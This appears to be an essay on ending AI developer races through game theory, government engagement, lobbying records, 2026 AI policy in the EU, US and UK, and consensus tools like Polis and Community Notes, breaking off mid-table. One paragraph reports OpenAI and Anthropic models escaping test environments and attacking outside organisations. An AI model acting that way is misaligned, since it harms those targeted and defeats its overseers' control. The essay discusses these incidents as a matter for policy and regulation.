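# Cooperation tools and government engagement as ways to reduce AI risk

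## Two ways to get competing AI developers to cooperate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, build most of them, while Chinese developers are trying to catch up. Many leaders of these companies say publicly that humans could lose control of AI, and many also say that no company can slow down alone because a rival would press ahead. Developers are in a race when they take more risk than they would like because they fear being overtaken.

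Most proposals for getting out of a race between AI developers take one of two approaches. One is to build cooperation tools, which are technologies that help parties understand each other, reach an agreement, or check and keep it. The other is government engagement, which means persuading, advising or pressing public officials to make rules or agreements, without relying on new technology. Scientists were already arguing in the 1960s over whether to use new technology or government to deal with nuclear weapons and population growth.

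### Why developers race

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement that says every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a prisoner's dilemma and listed what makes it so hard to escape: enormous investments, a stock market that depends heavily on AI, and the fear of losing the lead to China.

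The table gives example payoffs for a prisoner's dilemma between two developers, A and B, who each choose to be careful or to race. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for being careful and 1 for racing. Racing earns A one more point either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both being careful.

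Trust doesn't help here, because A still does better by racing even if it is certain that B will be careful. A promise to be careful doesn't help either, because whoever makes it gains by breaking it. Game theorists call this a commitment problem.

The numbers are illustrative. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a similar table and warn readers to look only at the ranking of the outcomes. They present it as the view of people who favour racing to AGI (artificial general intelligence), then reject that view. They argue that racing raises the risks for the racer too and makes opponents more likely to race, so a state that races may be misjudging its own interest.

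In effect, they object that the 4 in the table is too high. Suppose the lone racer gets 2 instead, perhaps because a developer that cuts corners has a fair chance of losing control of what it builds, and the other payoffs stay the same. A's best choice then depends on what it expects B to do. If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and only 2 for racing. If B races, A should still race, because it gets 1 for racing and 0 for being careful.

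Let p be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Being careful is worth 3p to A, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The two are equal at p = 0.5, and being careful is worth more above that. So a developer that thinks the other is at least 50% likely to be careful can be careful too, without any threat of punishment. This is called an assurance game, or a stag hunt, because assurance alone can be enough. But if each developer thinks the other is less than 50% likely to be careful, both will rationally race, even though both would prefer that they were both careful.

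The 50% threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. If the lone racer gets T, with T below 3, caution is A's better choice once p exceeds 1/(4 − T). A needs to be about 67% confident that B will be cautious when T = 2.5, but only 33% when T = 1. Anything that makes racing alone less rewarding, including detection and penalties, reduces the trust the parties need.

### Which game are they in?

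*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That seems a reasonable first guess, though in more detailed game-theoretic models, which game the parties face seems to depend on how bad they expect a disaster to be.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The paper compares racing with pacing, in which the leader holds back and lets safety catch up. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and only pacing is when the risk is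 high. In between, either can happen, as in the assurance game. Faster safety research favours pacing, but if the risk rises linearly, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

The firms in this model care only about their own profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about two states that could race to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A race is the only stable outcome in a scenario they call Preemption. In another, called Trust, both states prefer a mutual pause, but each worries that the other will exploit it.

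Their formulas show when one situation changes into the other. Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible. The states race if they consider a catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in the Trust situation. Above that, each would pause even if the other raced. If the loser instead gets 30% of the value of winning, the boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

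The decimals overstate how precise these figures are. The 15% is an interpretation of expert surveys, and the model's states choose only once, whereas real states can watch each other and change course. But the middle band is wide. On these assumptions, governments that thought a catastrophe would be a few times as bad as victory would be good would face a problem of trust.

Developers also might not want mutual caution at all. In the game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn more per round than two safe ones. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe collect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe collect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a final loss. Mutual safety gives the higher expected total only when the risk of that loss exceeds roughly 13%. Developers who think the risk is lower than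 that face no dilemma, because by their own estimate they both do better by racing.

The companies' public statements can't show which game they are in. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs had all endorsed the idea within nine hours. That is good evidence that their leaders prefer mutual caution (3 each) to mutual racing (1 each). But players in both games have that preference, and a chief executive in a prisoner's dilemma would endorse a joint slowdown and then race anyway.

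### Tools, governments and the mixed cases

An AI inspector is one example of a cooperation tool. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, proposes that AI systems could serve as arms inspectors that both sides trust not to leak secrets. In an agreement about AI itself, such an inspector might read a company's training records and tell its rivals only whether the company had kept to the agreed limit. The paper also lists automated negotiation, which could find deals that hurried or secretive human negotiators miss. It warns that such tools could also help a small clique hold power or help someone make threats more credible.

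Amodei's request for legal cover is an example of government engagement. He expected antitrust law to be an obstacle to talks between the labs, so he asked the US government to mediate the talks or at least enable them. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying subscribers to AI services sued the companies six days after Amodei's essay appeared. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, but argue that antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to do it together. Officials or courts have to remove this obstacle, because no invention would.

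Many cases combine government work and tool-building, such as a treaty that relies on sensors. In March 1963, while the United States was weighing a ban on nuclear tests, a congressional committee held a week of hearings on whether instruments could detect underground explosions and distinguish them from earthquakes. What diplomats could sensibly sign depended partly on this ability, and FAS Newsletter's *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963) reported considerable progress since the previous hearings two years earlier.

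Some tools also need government funding. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of AI development, rather than to limit that pace itself. Social scientists use the term "sociotechnical intervention" for a new technology introduced together with changes in how people and institutions use it. Most serious cooperation tools are of this kind, since even a working inspection tool is useless until someone gives it access.

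Some arrangements need neither a new device nor a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for example, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can verify its safety practices. But he also wanted governments to require the same of his competitors, as the table would suggest for a company that has just chosen to be careful on its own.

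### The older dispute over technological fixes

Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, made the best-known case for tools. *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) starts from the claim that social problems exist because many people, acting individually, behave in ways that harm society. Social engineers use laws, education or moral appeals to change what people want to do, which Weinberg thought was slow and heartbreaking work. A technological fix changes people's situation without trying to change what they want.

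He suggested that the hydrogen bomb had done more for peace than religious teaching, because a leader who orders a nuclear attack has perhaps a 50% chance of dying as a result. He also gave the example of the intrauterine contraceptive device, which required only one decision about birth control, while the pill requires one every day. The device still required some willingness, but much less than the pill.

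In the terms of the race game, Weinberg wanted to change the payoffs without changing the players. He said, borrowing an idea from H. G. Mesthene, that technology can alter the ground rules of social games and turn hopeless games into winning ones. Cutting the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 changes the race game in this way.

Yet he answered no to the question in his title. He thought technology would never replace social engineering, though it might make it less futile. He called technological fixes "metastable", meaning that they hold for a while, which gives society more time, but tend to replace one social problem with another. He ended with a plea for the two camps to work together.

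Weinberg's concession may have been partly tact. In *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, a history of the idea, Johnston (2018) found that Weinberg adjusted his message to his audience, sounding cautious with social scientists and optimistic with young engineers. In private, he called turning social problems into technological ones a "neat trick". But the argument behind his concession is sound, and later critics made it more forcefully. Johnston describes their complaints that technological fixes are often short-lived and can hide the real source of a problem.

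The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that some problems have no technical solution, by which he meant one that relies on new scientific methods alone and hardly asks people to change their values or morals. His famous example, which has the same structure as the race game but more players, is a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps nearly the whole gain, +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 in overgrazing, because everyone shares the damage. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails.

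Hardin thought appeals to conscience make things worse, because the people who respond to them lose out to the people who don't. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", of which taxes are an everyday example. He wanted to apply this to the number of children people have, but readers can reject that conclusion and still accept his reasoning about the pasture.

Hardin opened his essay by citing Wiesner and York (1964), who observed in *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* that both superpowers were growing steadily stronger but less safe. Jerome Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser and Herbert York the Pentagon's chief scientist, and both had helped to build nuclear weapons. They concluded that the dilemma had no technical solution, and that looking for one only in science and technology would make it worse.

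They reasoned that a defence against nuclear missiles would fail even if it stopped nine in ten, whereas shooting down a tenth of the attacking aircraft had been enough to win the Battle of Britain. Work on missile defence had also prompted the other side's engineers to invent decoys that defeated it.

In the next paragraph, which Hardin did not quote, Wiesner and York say that they are optimistic and that a solution exists. They saw the partial test ban of 1963 as a first step towards it and thought a complete ban with policing and inspection should follow. Their warning was against looking only to science and technology for solutions, and they had no objection to instruments that served a treaty.

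All three texts agree on that point. Weinberg thought that devices could make the social engineer's job easier but could not do it for him. Wiesner and York wanted a treaty with inspection. Even Hardin's example of coercion that people put up with, the parking meter, is a machine backed by law.

They disagreed, however, about civil defence. Weinberg credited the hydrogen bomb with a fragile peace and hoped that civil defence would make it more stable. Wiesner and York thought that shelters would do the opposite, because military planners on the other side would have to interpret a large shelter programme as preparation for a first strike. Whether shelters make peace more stable depends on how the rival interprets them, which can't be settled by engineering.

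Beryl Crowe replied to Hardin in 1969 that many of these problems with no technical solution have no political solution either. In Crowe's account, regulators start out backed by public outrage, but the public loses interest and the industry slowly takes over the agency meant to restrain it.

### What a working agreement needs

If neither devices nor governments are enough by themselves, it helps to look at each part of the job separately. An agreement between AI developers needs five things.

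1. Shared understanding. The parties need a similar enough picture of the danger, and of each other's intentions, to know which game they are playing. Otherwise two developers who are both willing to be careful can talk themselves into a race.

2. Terms. Somebody has to settle what "careful" means. Amodei's version of pacing allows training to continue, provided that companies take adequate time to make their models safe. Rivals could argue for months over "adequate".

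3. Checking. Each side must be able to find out whether the other is complying. Fudenberg and Koh show why delay matters here: when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a cheat can build a bigger lead before anyone responds, and pacing becomes harder to sustain.

4. Penalties. An assurance game may not need them. A prisoner's dilemma does, and between states they are scarce, because, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out, no global authority can enforce restraint.

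5. Parties willing to take part, and legally free to. The American labs have the antitrust suit to deal with. China's reaction may be the larger obstacle: the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, published two days after Amodei's essay, has China calling the campaign a "Cold War tactic".

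## How governments are persuaded to act, and what they have done

An agreement between AI developers needs penalties for those who break it, and the developers must be legally free to make it. Governments can provide both by fining companies that break safety rules and creating an antitrust exemption that lets rivals talk. To do this, officials have to see a problem, find time for it, draft a rule, pass it, build an agency to apply it, and then enforce it. Proposals fail at every step, but most fail early, without a vote.

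### From a first briefing to an enforced rule

Campaigners, academics and company staff do most of the persuading. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, described a common obstacle in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Policymakers they met in Washington often thought the companies had their AIs under control, while people in the industry said regulation would fix the problem. An adviser told them in June 2025 that Congress mostly didn't believe the companies' claims to be working on superintelligence.

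Disbelief is probably a smaller obstacle now. By September 2026, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk were all at odds with President Trump because he resisted more government oversight (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

An official who believes in the danger still has to get it onto the agenda. Party leaders, ministers and committee chairs decide how a legislature spends its time, and most proposals fail at this stage. In any Congress, most bills never get a committee vote. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, according to a count cited in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), and about half of them are meant to reduce harms. According to a news article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, Congress was unlikely to pass an AI law in 2026 because it had too few working days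 left.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in the British Parliament on 8 September to ban superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Within a week, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government did not support the bill. Such bills can attract attention, but they almost never become law unless the government, which controls most of the parliamentary timetable, gives them time.

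Legislators' staff usually draft bills, often with help from campaign groups or companies, and definitions are the hardest part. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Their bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules, and some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that the sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits the bill would ban.

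That complaint is serious and would apply to most bills of this kind, because a ban that takes effect only once superintelligence exists comes too late, and a ban on its precursors is likely to cover products people already use.

Cappelletti thought the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Bills that do pass are often weaker than first proposed. According to Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on.

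Civil servants then have to hire staff, write procedures and decide what counts as compliance, and few voters follow this work. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) used public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most had the institutions but were weaker at evaluating models, verifying compliance and holding anyone accountable. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. In the other countries, a regulator might not hear about a violation, and then could not begin the last step, enforcement.

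### ControlAI's record

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, publishes unusually detailed counts of its work with lawmakers. Its *Superintelligent AI* reports that it has briefed more than 400 of them in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany since November 2024. ControlAI's *For Strategic Partners* recommends a series of policies, starting with officials publicly acknowledging that AI could cause human extinction. The others are compulsory emergency shutdown mechanisms, restrictions on AI that can improve itself, and a ban on developing superintelligence until adequate security measures and international agreements are in place.

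Staff of the British campaign write to parliamentarians they have never met, brief those who agree to a meeting, and ask them to sign a short statement. They then encourage the signatories to speak publicly and act in Parliament. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that about three full-time advisers, starting with no contacts, held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures in the sixteen months to 5 May 2026. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed after a meeting. Members of the public sent over 10,000 emails, which brought in an estimated five to ten signatures.

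The House of Lords then held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs tabled an amendment, which Sobel had drafted with ControlAI's input, to a cyber security bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza wrote. In September more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's ban. The government refused, as it did with the bill itself.

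In Canada, one employee did most of ControlAI's work. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) describes briefing over 135 of the country's roughly 430 federal lawmakers since July 2025, and more than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the Canadian statement. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) credits the group with a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. In the US, where ControlAI had little more than one full-time person, lgonza reports briefings for 18 members of Congress and for staff in more than 90 congressional offices over about nine months.

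These are good numbers for so few people. lgonza compares the British campaign with eight others and puts its recruitment speed at or near the top. The comparison is somewhat less convincing because lgonza and a co-author belong, as they disclose, to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They also class signing the statement as a demanding request. That seems generous, because the statement asks the government to keep its own promise of binding regulation, so a Labour MP can sign it without opposing the party's stated policy.

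The signatures are also a long way from a majority. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sit at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, have signed. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign for a climate law got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, an easier request, after some 200,000 people had written to their MPs. A bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the campaign began and became the Climate Change Act in 2008, two years later. ControlAI has shown that it can convince individual lawmakers quickly. Its case for more funding depends on whether those lawmakers can then get a government to act, and so far the British government has not done so.

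### Industry's access and money

Ministers have more control over the agenda than backbenchers, and they mostly hear from companies. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its allies in British transparency records covering the end of 2024 and all of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. In the department responsible for AI policy, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups combined had 28. lgonza concedes that meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and ControlAI was mainly trying to reach backbenchers. But this imbalance in access to ministers is still the one to worry about if most proposals fail because nobody in government makes time for them.

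AI companies disclose what they spend on lobbying in Washington. POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given to political groups ahead of the November midterm elections. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

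*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two opposed donor networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm with large investments in AI and gave $25 million each.

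The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York State's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Campaign spending was not much more successful in November. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. It was the industry's largest expenditure on a competitive race in the general election. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million, and that most of their spending in competitive races supported candidates who lost.

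Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

Leading the Future could lose elections and still influence policy. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's backers also want to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. A legislator who has seen $8 million spent against a colleague may decide to work on something else, and election results would not show that effect.

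### The EU, the US and the UK in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest with binding law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

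Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a model's provider. If those are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and require access to it, including to source code. Article 93 lets it tell the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing at any of these stages.

Two incidents from the summer are the first test. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies volunteered some documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI,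 Anthropic* (2026), an account of Euronews' reporting.

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg's sources expected one in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The case could fail because the Act exempts research. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to them, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission may answer that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Act covers a model that a company sells but not the same model during testing, even if it escapes.

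The US government has relied on executive orders and older powers. A June 2026 order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice.

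Trump and six AI companies then signed another voluntary accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026). As of December, American policy still consists of voluntary commitments and an export-control power that the government has shown it will use.

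Britain has the least binding law of the three. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would seek such an agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. Until a bill passes, Britain's AI Security Institute can test a frontier model before release only if the developer cooperates.

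### What governments can do without consent

A voluntary tool works only on a company that accepts it. The outside evaluators Amodei invited into Anthropic have no right to enter a competitor's offices, and Anthropic could ask them to leave. By contrast, the Commission can fine a company that refuses it access, and the Commerce Department kept two finished models off the market for 19 days without needing Anthropic's consent.

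Government action matters most when one company refuses to cooperate. Suppose three of the four leading developers agree to be careful and the fourth refuses. An AI mediator, a system that proposes deals all the parties might accept, can't help with a company that wants no deal. A law can bind that company, and the other three might welcome it because it protects them from being undercut. Hardin called this kind of arrangement "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon."

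Whether the law deters a developer depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of incurring it. In the example payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, racing always earns one point more than being careful. A penalty removes the temptation to race if its size times the chance of incurring it is more than one point. The EU's maximum fine for a large company is 3% of a year's turnover, so a developer that sees a 50% chance of paying the maximum expects to lose 1.5% of its turnover. If racing could win it a much larger share of the market, it may treat the fine as a cost. Losing the right to sell the model is a far heavier penalty, because it takes away part of what the company was racing for.

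Governments can also compel developers only where they can enforce their rules. The EU can keep a model out of Europe, but it can't easily stop an American company from training that model in the United States and using it internally. The US government can directly compel the leading American developers, which makes its choices more important than Europe's, but it has much less power over Chinese companies.

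### Objections to relying on governments

A common complaint is that governments are too slow. Rusbridger argues in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* that AI is developing so fast that even the people building it don't understand it, let alone lawmakers. The history of the AI Act supports the complaint about slowness. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models, and the power to enforce those rules took effect more than five years after the proposal.

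But the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in the same month as the executive order, because the export-control power already existed. Governments can use an existing power within days but take years to create a new one, which is an argument for creating emergency powers early, as the British shutdown amendment would.

Chatham House, by contrast, thinks that durable governance of AI may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing has become politically more damaging than coordinating. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accepts that some failures will happen and worries that companies and agencies would then be discussing what to do for the first time. He proposes a registry, run by a public authority, in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans in advance. Each plan would list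 the event that would trigger action, the organisation's response, and the resources it had set aside. An organisation that failed to act on its own trigger could forfeit a bond. The registry would save time in the first few days of a crisis, but it would not prevent one.

Regulators also have less money and information than the companies they regulate. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major labs spend in a week. Chatham House also says that agencies rely on what developers choose to tell them.

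The comparison of budgets is a little unfair, since inspecting a model costs much less than building one. A regulator needs the right to see the evidence and enough staff who can understand it. Regulators in Europe have had that right since August, so part of Chatham House's complaint is out of date there. The staff shortage is harder to fix, because the same few companies compete to hire these people.

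Crowe warned about regulatory capture, in which an industry takes over its regulators. Mengesha's account of the incentives explains why this can happen without bribery. Safety measures help everyone a little and cost a few companies a lot, so those companies have far more reason to attend every meeting. Campaign Legal Center goes further and argues that corporations tend to get the policies they paid for.

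The midterm results count against that claim for elections, but they provide little evidence about ministries and agencies, where British meeting records show companies doing most of the talking. Anthropic's support for stricter rules does not settle the matter either, because any company may prefer rules that suit it better than its rivals. Campaign Legal Center wants fuller disclosure of political money and better enforcement of the rules that keep outside groups independent of candidates. Mengesha proposes that an independent technical panel oversee his registry, and its rotating membership would make the panel harder to win over.

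Elections can undo what earlier officials did. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Support in a legislature can fall as quickly. The Conservative Environment Network, one of lgonza's comparison campaigns, had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election, because all of them belonged to the party that lost. ControlAI's signatories come from several parties, which should make its support more durable. Statutes last longer than orders, and EU statutes may last longest, since no single national election can lead to their repeal. Even so, a government can neglect a law without repealing it, and Chatham House sees the EU drifting from safety towards competitiveness.

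Secrecy is a particular problem with the American approach. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials have good reason to withhold test results that could show criminals how to misuse a model, but the case for keeping the passing standard secret seems weaker. Companies can't plan to meet a standard they don't know, and outsiders can't tell whether the government stopped a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason. The EU's powers and exemptions are at least public, so lawyers can argue about them.

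Finally, a government may join the race to develop AI. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety in October, despite progress at a summit with President Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Chatham House thinks neither country can currently accept an enforceable agreement. The United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China can't accept inspectors with access to confidential models. Officials in that position may use their power over developers to make them work faster.

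Campaigners can accidentally increase the pressure on governments to race to build superintelligence. An official who hears that superintelligence would decide the balance of power may conclude that their own country must build it first. ControlAI calls superintelligence a threat to national security, which officials could take as a reason either to prevent it or to build it first.

The effect of briefing a government about AI may depend on what officials learn about the danger. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states' willingness to pause depended on how bad they thought a catastrophe would be. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can win a race to superintelligence unless someone first solves the technical problem of controlling it. A briefing that conveys this could move a government towards restraint, while a briefing about AI's power alone could do the reverse. Even a well-briefed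 government may refuse to hold back all its own developers while it expects its rival to press on, and it can't change that expectation with a domestic law.

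## Tools that help large groups find common ground

AI developers can't agree on terms until they see the danger similarly, and a government that wants to regulate them needs to know what the public would support. Some cooperation tools try to build shared understanding among hundreds or thousands of people who disagree.

Researchers have studied three of these tools closely. Polis collects votes on short statements, Community Notes collects ratings of proposed corrections to social media posts, and the Habermas Machine writes statements for a group to approve. All three look for support across existing divisions, because a simple majority may come from one large camp.

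### Polis

Polis is open-source software for online consultations. The organiser writes some opening statements, and participants see them one at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to each other, but they can add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on.

Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which participants differ most, then turns the table into a two-dimensional map where people who vote alike are close together. A clustering algorithm divides the map into two to five opinion groups. Finally, Polis looks for statements with "group informed consensus", which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) defines as a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any group.

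Suppose 900 participants form one group and 100 form another. 95% of the large group and 5% of the small one support statement A, 860 people in total. Statement B has the support of 75% of each group, or 750 people. A gets more votes, but Polis would rank B higher as common ground.

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with a median of 332 participants and found that the results depend on the software and the organisers as well as the voters. Polis always looks for at least two groups, so it can make a fairly united public look divided. It also builds each new grouping on the previous one as votes arrive, and the published data don't include the intermediate steps. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, the number matched Polis's in only 70 of 112 conversations.

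From 2018 until March 2025, Polis showed people popular statements more often than unpopular ones. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with had 121 times the priority of an equally distinctive one that everyone disagreed with. A bug then removed this weighting until July 2026, so levels of agreement from the two periods may not be comparable.

Organisers also have a lot of influence. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements and rejected about 45% of all statements participants submitted, although the share in a typical conversation was lower. Gelauff also cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, in which people felt better represented by a summary from an algorithm based on voting theory than by Polis's summary.

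A statement that wins 75% support in each of two hostile groups is still informative, however Polis divided people into those groups. But the number of groups, which press reports tend to lead with, is one of the least reliable things Polis produces.

### Community Notes

On X, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X originally showed a note if a large enough majority found it helpful. In February 2022 it switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Meta has since adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

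The algorithm models the rating that user u gives to note n as follows:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is how generous this rater usually is, and i_n is the note's own effect. The last term represents shared viewpoint, and is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The algorithm has no data on anyone's politics. It fits all these values together to bring the predictions close to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values.

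According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note can appear only if its own effect, i_n, is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint factor, f_n, is between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass further checks, such as having helpful ratings outnumber unhelpful ones by a minimum margin.

The table uses made-up values for two notes to show what the viewpoint term does. The raters are equally generous and split into two camps, with f_u at +0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other, and μ is 0.3.

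| | i_n | f_n | Rating from first camp | Rating from second camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
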